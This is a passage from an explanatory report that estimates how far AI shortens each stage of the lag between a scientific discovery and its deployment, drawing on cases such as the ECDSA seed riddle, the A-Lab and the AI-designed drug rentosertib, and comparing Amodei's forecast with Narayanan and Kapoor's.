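The sum of these medians is only a rough guide to the total time, for the reason just given, but it comes to about 22 years for an ordinary vaccine and a little under two for COVID-19. If only the first stage had sped up, by the same factor of 16, the total would still have been about nine years.

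The comparison makes the pandemic effort look somewhat faster than it was, because it starts from the idea for the particular vaccine, and by then researchers had studied coronaviruses for decades. The University of Oxford's team, for example, had already worked on a vaccine against MERS, a related disease. Moving so fast was also expensive. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that the US government alone spent between $18 billion and $23 billion on developing COVID-19 vaccines.

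Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, list four ways to shorten a medical lag: adding resources, working in parallel, accepting more risk, and improving processes. Improving processes shortens individual components of the lag, as AI might. Working in parallel leaves each component as long as before but makes them overlap, so the simple sum of their lengths no longer gives the total lag.

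### When components overlap or queues form

If two components run side by side and the next step needs both, only the slower one counts:

time for the pair = the larger of *t*₁/*s*₁ and *t*₂/*s*₂

For a whole project, the new lag is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Speeding up a step off this path saves no time. Wang points out that a faster design tool may not deliver a chip any sooner if the design would already have been ready before its turn for review.

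Speeding up one step can also turn a parallel step into the bottleneck. Suppose that trials take seven years and that a company builds a factory during the first five, so the factory adds nothing to the lag. If AI makes the trials three times faster, they finish in two years and four months, but the factory still takes five years. The total time falls from seven years to five, a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of three. A similar problem worried vaccine planners in 2020. Hanney and colleagues had left manufacturing out of their original tracks because it seldom limits the development of a new medicine. It became one of the main concerns once developers were hoping to finish in a year or so and supply the whole world.

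Overlap also makes the published timings harder to use. The screening study that began in 1984 is recorded as taking five years because the next trial started in 1989. If AI had halved the time the study needed, the next trial might have started sooner, or it might still have had to wait for its own funding. Dividing the five years by a speed-up factor is safe only if the trial's start depended on progress in the study. Forecasters can rarely tell this from dates alone, so they need to know why each step started when it did.

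Faster work at one stage can slow down the next. For example, a testing centre that can handle ten candidate drugs a year keeps up if it receives eight. If AI doubles the supply to sixteen, the backlog grows by six a year, and each new arrival waits longer than the one before. To avoid this, according to Wang, the work arriving in a given period has to stay below what the available staff and machines can do in that time. The danger is greatest when researchers use AI to try more ideas instead of finishing the same ones sooner. The centre could test only the best ten each year. Those might move quickly, but the other six would join the findings that wait unnoticed.

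The amount of work needn't stay fixed either. If a reliable simulation let researchers skip half of their experiments, the experimental component would take fewer years even before any speed-up factor applied. Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models AI's effect on research as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The lag formula treats bottlenecks as absolute, because time saved in one component can't replace work in another. It therefore overstates the lag when researchers can work around the slow step.

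### What an added link costs

The same arithmetic applies to chains of findings. In the data of Ahmadpoor and Jones, the average delay rose from 6.66 years at one citation link to 19.62 at six, which gives:

(19.62 − 6.66) / 5 ≈ 2.6 years per added link

If AI made the added links ten times faster and left the first 6.66 years alone, a six-link chain would take:

6.66 + 5 × 0.26 ≈ 8 years

This is close to the lag for a single link. If we instead use the delay counted back from patents, which is 22.70 years at six links, the time each link adds rises to 3.2 years, but the new total rises only to 8.3 years. On these assumptions, a finding in basic science would give hardly more notice than one that an inventor could use directly.

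The tenfold figure is a strong assumption, because each link involves some mix of waiting, desk research and experiments, and AI would have to speed up all of them. If the mix and the speed-up factors were the same as in the 24-year example, each added link would go only 2.6 times faster, and the six-link chain would take nearly 12 years.

Another problem is that the 2.6 years is an average difference between groups of papers, so it does not show how the lag for a given finding would change if someone added or removed a link. The groups differ in many ways besides the number of links. Papers six links from a patent, for instance, come from a different mix of fields than papers one link away, and Weber's data showed that the years per step vary by field. A paper also usually has to be old before a chain of six links can connect it to a patent, so the long chains that researchers can observe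 come disproportionately from old papers and slower times.

AI could also change which steps people publish. A company whose AI systems worked through five intermediate results in a few months might publish none of them and file a patent that cited only the original paper. The citation data would then show a chain of only one link, and outsiders would have no intermediate papers to read.

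## How far AI shortens ideas, literature search, proofs and software

The 24-year example included 13 years of waiting and desk research, each with an invented speed-up factor of 10. Both consist of reading, thinking and computing, which AI systems can do without a laboratory, so the gains should be largest here. Evidence from 2026 supports a factor of 10 or more for some calculations, but estimates for whole research projects are closer to 2.

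### Why findings lie unused

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets almost no attention for years and then suddenly gets a lot. The citation researcher Anthony van Raan used a strict rule that required at most one citation a year on average in the first ten years, then at least five a year in the next ten. Du, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Patent citations to scientific papers as early signs for predicting delayed recognition* that this rule picked out 389 papers in physics, 265 in chemistry and 367 in engineering and computer science. Patents cited between 16% and 35% of them, depending on the field, compared with about 4% of all papers.

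That comparison favors the sleeping beauties, because the rule for identifying them includes only papers that eventually collect at least 50 citations. For a fairer comparison, Du and colleagues ranked about 20,000 papers from *Science* and *Nature*, all with at least 200 citations, by how late the citations came. Patents cited 99 of the 200 papers with the latest recognition and 70 of the 200 with the earliest. The 99 papers also had about five times as many citing patents per paper as the 70.

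For 69 of those 99 papers, the first patent citation came before scientific interest took off. Across all 99, it came 6.7 years earlier on average. Some inventors had thus noticed findings that most scientists were still ignoring and that would have seemed dormant judging by journal citations alone. The gap was shorter for more recent papers, but this is weak evidence that waits are shrinking, because those papers had fewer years in which a long gap could show up.

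Findings may go unused because the people who could use them work in another field. Du and colleagues cite research in which many sleeping beauties gained attention when somebody found an application in a different field, such as a statistical method that became useful in biology. Other papers go unnoticed until a prominent author draws attention to them, or meet resistance because they contradict what most scientists believe. Some findings, like the enzyme later used in PCR, need another invention to make them useful.

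AI search should help most when the right people have missed a finding. No biologist can keep up with the statistics journals, but the leading AI models seem to have absorbed much of the literature in many fields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 research problems in theoretical physics, many of which needed detailed formulas from particular papers. The two best agents solved 46 without web access.

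Recalling a formula for a stated problem is easier than noticing that an old finding matters for a problem nobody has connected it with. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a toolkit for exact calculations. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how Claude connected these calculations to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but of little scientific interest until Schwartz worked with experts in those fields to find questions they cared about. AI had made it easy to search for connections, but people still had to judge what was worth pursuing.

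Scientists also rarely use AI to look for new ideas. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2% of the sessions in Claude and 2.1% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But the scientists interviewed for the study considered developing ideas and hypotheses the most important activity for making discoveries.

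### A riddle solved in half an hour

AI recently ended one long wait in cryptography. ECDSA, a method for creating and checking digital signatures, relies on mathematical curves that the US government has standardised. A published procedure derives part of each curve from an arbitrary number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 but did not explain where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to plant a secret weakness.

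The best lead was a story that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had produced the seeds from a joke sentence and then forgotten the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives one remembered version of the sentence, "Bob and Jerry rule". People who followed this lead found nothing. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started with the time on a computer's clock.

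Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes rewriting the procedure and confirming the result. He estimates that the procedure left the NSA with barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion possible choices, too few to have steered the process towards a rare kind of weak curve. It is still unclear why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published.

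Forecasters can't use the speed-up factor of more than 50,000 that comes from dividing the three years since the bounty by half an hour. Nobody had worked on the riddle full time for three years, and the half hour leaves out Valsorda's check. The problem also suited an AI system unusually well, because anyone could test a guess against the published seeds and the calculations take minutes on a modern computer. Leaving out the joke sentence, which had sent people in the wrong direction, may have helped too.

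The answer also didn't lead to an application. Anthropic tells readers they don't need to do anything differently. The case is good evidence that AI can quickly end a wait when the question is clear and the answer is easy to test. It is much weaker evidence about findings like the PCR enzyme, where nobody had yet thought of the question.

### Calculations and proofs

The physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* allow a better comparison, because their contributors knew roughly how long such work takes people. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 for an average of $2.33 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but when the contributors checked, they found mistakes in their own solutions.

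*TheoPhysEval* allowed up to eight hours for most tasks, but *FrontierPhysics* (2026) is a better guide to typical running times. It measured agents on physics research tasks from start to finish, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took a median of 1.05 hours. If a *TheoPhysEval* problem also takes about an hour, the agent is around eight times faster than an expert who needs a full working day, and about 30 times faster than a physicist from a neighbouring field who needs four days. These factors are rough because the two sets of tasks differ.

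The problems were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends an existing result by known methods. Such calculations come late in a project, after somebody has chosen a worthwhile question and turned it into something that can be calculated. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents are poor at switching to a related problem when the first proves too hard, and they often suggest new problems that dwell on details physicists find dull. The researchers say these weaknesses may be one reason agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

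A challenge from the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel fits this pattern. He wanted a test that people already knew how to do but that was hard because of the amount of computation. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude completed the calculation a month after he issued the challenge.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI systems now also produce the central ideas. One example is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. For decades, researchers had looked for a method that finds it without random choices and in time proportional to the size of the network. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that they had verified the argument, then simplified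 and clarified it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife had spent about two years on the problem, describes this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The result is a major advance in theory, but it will hardly change what engineers can do. The best earlier method was slower by a factor of less than five for any network anyone could build. AI also proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts had not expected to exist, and that it does not affect how people build quantum computers.

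AI ended a 17-year wait for that proof. This brought the discovery forward but does not shorten the lag between discovery and deployment.

Checking a result can be a bottleneck once AI has produced it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood hardly any of the proofs. Some came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The AI-generated proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At a thousand lines an hour, one person would need more than eight working years to read it.

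A computer check removes most of this delay for anyone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method still has to understand it or rely on an AI system to adapt it. Most research outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to do more of the checking themselves.

### From saved hours to finished research

Faster tasks shorten the lag only if they lead to earlier results. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of this time back into research. Yet nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu.

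If a scientist used to spend 20 hours a week on desk research and now does the same work in 13, the work is about 1.5 times faster. If it used to take 30 hours, saving the same 7 hours makes it about 1.3 times faster. These speedups are far smaller than those for single calculations, partly because scientists use AI for only some of their work and have to check its output. They are also based on the scientists' own estimates of the time they saved, which may be wrong.

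The growing backlog suggests that some of the time saved is lost to waiting at a later stage. The survey also found that scientists spend a lot of time checking AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT, who asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. The users followed up more often on requests that needed more expertise.

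Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months. Six months on, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not put out any more papers. Because access was assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than a survey would give.

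Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. Many researchers in the control group also used AI, which narrowed the difference between the groups. For example, 35% of the control group used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code. So the trial doesn't rule out that coding agents speed up social science, but it shows that activity can rise before results do, or without any rise in results.

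Starting more projects can even make each one take longer. Suppose a researcher has four projects under way and finishes two a year, so each takes two years. If the researcher starts 14% more but still finishes two a year, they will have 4.28 projects under way after a year, and at that pace a new one will take nearly two months longer.

Researchers who had chosen to use coding agents before the trial did produce more papers than those who had not, but much of the difference may be due to which researchers chose to use them. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), an earlier survey of 1,260 researchers, found that those at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use such tools, and researchers at top universities might well have published more anyway.

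Anthropic has also modelled what would happen if scientists everywhere made full use of current AI systems. Radar Digital reports that output would rise by factors of 1.96 in computing, 2.02 in statistics and 1.41 in chemistry. In the model, AI takes over between 27% and 52% of the hours researchers spend on a new project, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. By Amdahl's law, removing those shares of the work gives factors of 1.4 and 2.1, so the estimates are consistent with each other. However, they are model results, and they concern output, which can rise without any project finishing sooner.

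In the same model, output in some fields would rise 15 to 16 times on the same budget if much more capable AI took over every stage that is not physical work. Scientists disagree about when that might happen. Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, most of them in the life and health sciences and already familiar with AI. About 40% expect models to carry out whole research projects on their own by 2030, while 16% think models never will.

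Finishing a project still requires work that AI does less well, and Codreanu told Gamble that such tasks hold back discovery. In Anthropic's study, AI worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of biology and biomedicine sessions in Claude Science, a specialised research tool, but in only 23.7% of those in ordinary Claude. Radar Digital points out that this autonomy applied to particular tasks, not complete projects. Forecasters should be wary of using results on single tasks to estimate how much AI speeds up whole projects.

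### Software

Programming should be relatively easy for AI to speed up, because a computer can run the code and many of the tests. But releasing software also requires people to decide what the program should do, agree on its design, review the changes and deal with faults that the tests miss. If AI speeds up only the coding, these steps limit how much sooner the software can be released.

Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 40% of the time from plan to release and that AI makes it five times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole job then goes about 1.5 times faster, and even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times faster. With the same fivefold speed-up in coding, the whole job would go about 1.3 times faster if coding took 30% of the time and about 1.9 times faster if it took 60%. The overall speed-up would be larger if AI also took over some of the design and review.

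The trial with social scientists suggests a similar gap between coding and research output. Anthropic found that participants given Claude Code were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%) and for robustness checks (39% against 28%), which test whether a finding holds when the method changes. Both tasks involve a lot of programming, but the extra help had not led to more papers within six months.

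Counts of code written or changes proposed can also mislead a forecaster. Developers may use AI to write more code for each release, or split their work into smaller changes. A developer who runs several agents at once could complete twice as many changes even though each change takes as long as before.

### Estimates for the three components

The factors below apply to AI systems and working habits in late 2026. Programming in a scientific project counts as desk research, and the separate software row covers applications that are themselves programs.

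| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting unnoticed | 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Desk research | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Software, from plan to release | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The factors for waiting are especially uncertain, because nobody has measured how much faster findings come into use when scientists search with AI. They depend on a judgement about why findings wait. Suppose that a share *m* of the waiting time exists only because the right people missed the finding, and that AI makes this part ten times shorter:

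speed-up for waiting = 1 / ((1 − *m*) + *m*/10)

If *m* is 50%, the factor is 1.8, and if *m* is 80%, it is 3.6. If every finding first needs some other invention, *m* is zero and AI search saves no time. The true factor could be higher than the formula gives if AI also speeds up the missing inventions.

For desk research, the low value comes from the hours scientists say they save, and the middle value from Anthropic's model of computing and statistics. The high value of 3 is a judgement that allows for better AI models and wider use. Wider use alone could matter a good deal, since the share of quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys who regularly use coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

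A much higher factor, about 8 to 30, is reasonable when the only remaining step is a well-defined calculation whose answer people can check. The same may be true of some proofs. A forecaster should look for such cases separately, because an average for the whole field would hide them.

The software values are assumptions taken from the invented example, in which coding takes 30%, 40% or 60% of the time from plan to release. A forecaster with records from real software projects should use the shares found there instead.

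In the 24-year example, the middle values for waiting and desk research shorten the lag to about 15 years if the factors for the other components stay the same. The low values give 20 years and the high values 12, compared with 9.3 under the earlier tenfold factors. Even with the high values, experiments, trials, approval and adoption take up eight of the 12 years.

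## How far AI shortens experiments, trials, approval, production and adoption

The rest of the lag depends on materials, patients, officials and builders, so faster thinking can shorten only some of it. Cells take days to grow, and a trial that follows patients for a year lasts at least a year. But researchers also lose a lot of time to failed experiments, waiting for equipment and trouble recruiting enough patients for trials, and better decisions could save some of that time.

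For experiments done one after another, the two kinds of time combine like this:

total time = number of rounds × (time the experiment itself needs + time for everything around it)

Suppose a biologist needs ten rounds of experiments, each with one week for cells to grow and two weeks for planning, preparation and analysis. The work takes 210 days. If AI and robots cut the two weeks to one day, it takes 80 days, which is 2.6 times faster. If better choices also halve the number of rounds, it takes 40 days, which is 5.3 times faster. Cells are then growing on 35 of the 40 days, so the biologist can save much more time only by finding an experiment that doesn't need them to grow.

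### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California works this way to make inorganic powders, including materials for batteries:

1. Researchers start with a list of compounds that should be stable according to computer calculations.
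2. A machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposes ingredients and a temperature.
3. Robots mix the powders and bake them in a furnace.
4. An instrument records how the product scatters X-rays, and software works out from the pattern which compounds it contains.
5. If there is too little of the target compound, the software proposes a different recipe and the robots try again.

The A-Lab became famous when *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that it had made 41 of 58 attempted new compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The following year, Chemistry World reported on a critique by other researchers, who concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

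In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later accepted part of the criticism. They had used "new" to mean new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily to science. They dropped one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also checked the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. That leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%.

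The robots had therefore made most of the intended products. The problems were in identifying some of the products and in the claim of novelty, and resolving them took far longer than the 17 days of experiments. A forecast that counts only the robots' time would leave out this delay.

The A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Automation doesn't shorten a three-hour bake, so much of the gain probably comes from handling many samples and working through the night. This helps most when a project needs many separate experiments, and least when each one has to wait for the last. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the fault remotely.

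Other laboratories have reached a similar stage. Ginkgo Bioworks connected its robots to an AI agent from OpenAI. The agent ran more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The method makes proteins without growing living cells, so it avoids a delay that faster thinking can't remove. Jason Kelly, who runs Ginkgo, thinks lab automation is roughly where Waymo's driverless cars were five years ago.

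AI seems to speed up whole drug projects by much less than a factor of 100. The Swiss drug company Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster. If that means a quarter less time, the work went about 1.3 times as fast.

### One AI-designed drug, stage by stage

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used one AI system to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug.

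The later dates come from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) and *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, and from Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Proffitt's article dates the first phase III patient to September 2025, but the company didn't announce the trial until July 2026, so the table uses September 2026.

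| Stage | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate drug | mid-2019 | February 2021 | 1.5 |
| Candidate to start of phase I | February 2021 | February 2022 | 1.0 |
| Start of phase I to start of phase IIa | February 2022 | April 2023 | 1.2 |
| Start of phase IIa to start of phase III | April 2023 | September 2026 | 3.4 |
| Start of phase III to results (planned) | September 2026 | December 2029 | 3.3 |
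| Results to approval (planned) | December 2029 | September 2030 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | about 11 |

Insilico went from a target to a phase I trial in two and a half years, a step that often takes three to six, according to *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026). Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The plan allows about 8.6 years from the start of phase I to approval.

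If the early work had taken the usual three to six years and the later stages had taken the same time, the total would have been 11.6 to 14.6 years. AI therefore makes the whole project 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast, even though it may have more than doubled the speed of the early work. Rentosertib is a favourable case, because it is Insilico's lead drug and has passed every trial so far. The last two stages are still planned, and the drug could still fail.

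### Where trials could save time

The phase III trial will have 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks. Insilico expects to need 26 months to enrol them, another 12 months to treat the last one and about a month to produce the first results, 39 months in all. The company expects to use about 50 hospitals and clinics, so each would find about one patient every four months. AI that searched medical records for suitable patients could shorten enrolment, but even if all 320 joined on the first day, the trial would still take 13 months, a third of the planned time.

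A smaller trial would also finish sooner. For a given level of statistical confidence, the number of patients needed follows this rule:

patients needed ∝ (variation between patients / size of the drug's effect)²

A trial can halve its number of patients if the effect is 1.4 times as large relative to the variation. AI might produce this larger effect by picking out the patients most likely to respond. With 160 patients and the same pace of enrolment, the trial would take 26 months instead of 39, making it 1.5 times as fast.

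Cutting the treatment period is harder to justify. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in the phase IIa trial, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3. But that trial had only 71 patients in four groups. Doctors also need to know whether the benefit lasts, and computing can't replace watching patients for a year unless an earlier measurement reliably predicts the outcome.

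The earlier trial ran for 16 months, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Phase III was then planned to start two years after the trial's last follow-up visit. According to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025), the gaps between trials typically total 17 months over a whole drug programme, down from 32 months in 2022. Companies spend some of this time analysing data and consulting regulators, and some of it on decisions they could make sooner.

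So far the drug industry as a whole has not become faster. The median time from the first human trial to approval was ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). It had been 8.9 years in 2024, and over the same year the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). This is only weak evidence that AI does not speed up development, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years had its first human trial in 2015.

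As a rough illustration, suppose a ten-year programme has three trials in a row, each with 16 months of enrolment, and a total of 17 months of gaps. Together these take up 65 of the 120 months. If AI halved both enrolment and gaps, the programme would take about 7.3 years, making it about 1.4 times as fast.

### Fewer failures

AI may also help companies choose drugs that fail less often. Santoro (2026) describes how Boston Consulting Group examined the results of roughly two dozen molecules that companies had discovered with AI and tested in people. Between 80 and 90% of them succeeded in phase I, compared with about half of drugs historically. In phase II their success rate was around 40%, which is normal.

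*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) offers an explanation for why AI seems to help more in phase I trials than in phase II. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI seems to predict well. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on how the disease works. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) includes an objection by Bender and colleagues that even the phase I advantage may be partly an illusion, because many AI programmes use familiar targets and chemistry that were less likely to cause safety problems anyway.

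A more recent comparison found a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a phase I success rate of 75% for AI-assisted programmes at small drug companies, well above the rate at similar companies without AI, but no difference in phase II. The group was small, and too few drugs had finished phase III to compare.

Santoro reports that, if phase III success rates stay as they were, the overall chance of an AI-designed drug reaching the market would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. Suppose ten companies each test one drug for the same disease. If the drugs' chances are independent and at the middle of each range, the probability that at least one succeeds rises from 54% to 77%. Each drug's trials take as long as before, but patients are less likely to have to wait for a later group of drugs. The gain would be smaller if all ten drugs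 acted on the same target, since they would tend to fail together.

A large laboratory doesn't ensure that a drug candidate will succeed. Recursion, whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, stopped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 because the early signs of benefit did not last.

AI-designed drugs besides rentosertib have now reached the last stages of testing. An AI-engineered antibody from Generate:Biomedicines entered phase III in December 2025, according to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs (2026). The furthest along is arguably zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda. In a direct comparison, it cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for a rival drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide by mid-March 2027 whether to approve it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide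 on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed is disputed. IntuitionLabs traces it to physics-based computer modelling that began around 2016, against a target researchers had already validated. If the FDA approves it on schedule, it will have taken about 11 years, about as long as is planned for rentosertib.

### Approval, crops and power plants

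The FDA aims to review a new drug in ten months, or six if it gets priority, according to IntuitionLabs. AI could help companies prepare applications and officials check them. But even an instant decision would shorten a ten-year programme by less than a year.

Approval seems to matter more for genetically modified crops, which take about 16.5 years on average from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO. Much of that time is spent on development, because breeders have to adapt each crop to the local soil, climate and pests. Field tests depend on growing seasons. Breeders can fit two seasons into a year by planting in both hemispheres, and AI could help them test fewer poor varieties, but they still have to wait for a dry summer to see how a crop grows in one.

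Rules affect how quickly farmers adopt an approved crop. Genetically modified cotton reached 80% of South Africa's cotton land within five years, compared with roughly ten in the United States. WIPO attributes the difference partly to South Africa's simpler approval procedures, which a government could introduce without AI.

Energy technologies spread even more slowly, because people have to build them. Nuclear power took 20 years to reach 1% of the market in France. Direct reduced iron, which is made without melting the ore, took six decades. WIPO attributes such differences to cost, infrastructure, regulation and how easily builders can add capacity in small units.

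Growth by repeated doubling helps explain such long periods. Going from 0.001% of a market to 1% means growing a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. That takes 20 years if each doubling takes two years, and 60 if each takes six. AI can speed up a doubling by shortening design, planning and ordering, but workers still have to build the plants.

Suppose design and planning take a third of the time needed to build a factory, and AI makes them twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, the factory is finished 1.2 times as fast. If they take half the time and AI makes them three times as fast, the factory is finished 1.5 times as fast. A first plant or small batch can be ready many years before a technology reaches 1% of the market. A forecast of deployment therefore needs the time to build that first plant or batch, and the time to reach 1% of the market greatly overstates it.

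### Two views of the limits

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. His prediction is conditional on what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for weeks, control laboratory equipment and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

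Amodei accepts that cells grow at a fixed speed, that data can be lacking and that trials involve people and laws. His argument for a tenfold speed-up rests on these premises:

- AI will do nearly everything that biologists do, including designing and running experiments, and will not just analyse their data.
- Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology.
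- Such discoveries depend mainly on insight. A small number of people make them, and often could have made them years earlier.
- Most of them don't depend on each other, so AI systems can pursue many at once.
- Given time, intelligence finds ways around other limits, for example by replacing animal experiments with quicker ones.

Amodei gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The enzyme used in PCR is another example, as it also went unused for a long time. However, Amodei chose successful discoveries. Including promising ideas that failed for lack of data would make insight seem less important.

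The evidence from drug trials is less favourable. AI-designed molecules still fail in phase II at the usual rate, so better design has not made up for gaps in what biologists know about disease. If trials and approval keep taking ten years, a drug that enters trials the day powerful AI arrives would reach patients at the end of Amodei's longest period. Researchers could test many drugs in parallel in that time, but they couldn't use the full results of one generation to design the next. If trials and approval took two years, five generations would fit into the same decade.

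The COVID-19 vaccines show that very short trials are possible when governments spend heavily and infections are common enough to give quick results. Trials for a slow disease like pulmonary fibrosis are harder to shorten. Tenfold progress in laboratory discoveries therefore seems more plausible than tenfold progress in treatments, at least in the first decade. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) describes its view of the size of such forecasts as "cautiously ambivalent".

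The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, explains that they separate invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, which turns it into a useful product, and from diffusion, in which people and organisations take the product up. They have several reasons for expecting delays:

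- Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Factories, for example, had to reorganise to make good use of electricity.
- Laws and social norms may have to change too.
- AI systems increasingly need to learn from real use, so slow adoption also slows down innovation. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Many people can therefore use a technology without using it much, so ChatGPT's spread around the world in days doesn't refute the argument that deployment is slow. The slow spread of energy technologies and the lengthening of drug programmes also fit that argument.

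Other evidence shows that institutional limits can change. South African cotton farmers adopted modified seed twice as fast as American farmers, and regulators let vaccine developers overlap their trials during the pandemic. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues seem to use AI far more than the workers in Narayanan's figures did, so researchers may be among the quickest to adopt it.

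The two forecasts are partly compatible, because Amodei is mostly concerned with research and medicine, and Narayanan and Kapoor with society as a whole. Discoveries could come ten times faster while most of them wait years for trials, factories and customers. Such a backlog would matter for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that this gives society many chances to intervene. That argument is much more reassuring about products that need millions of users and regulatory approval than about a finding that one group could take from the backlog and use alone.

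### Estimates, and the delays that some users could skip

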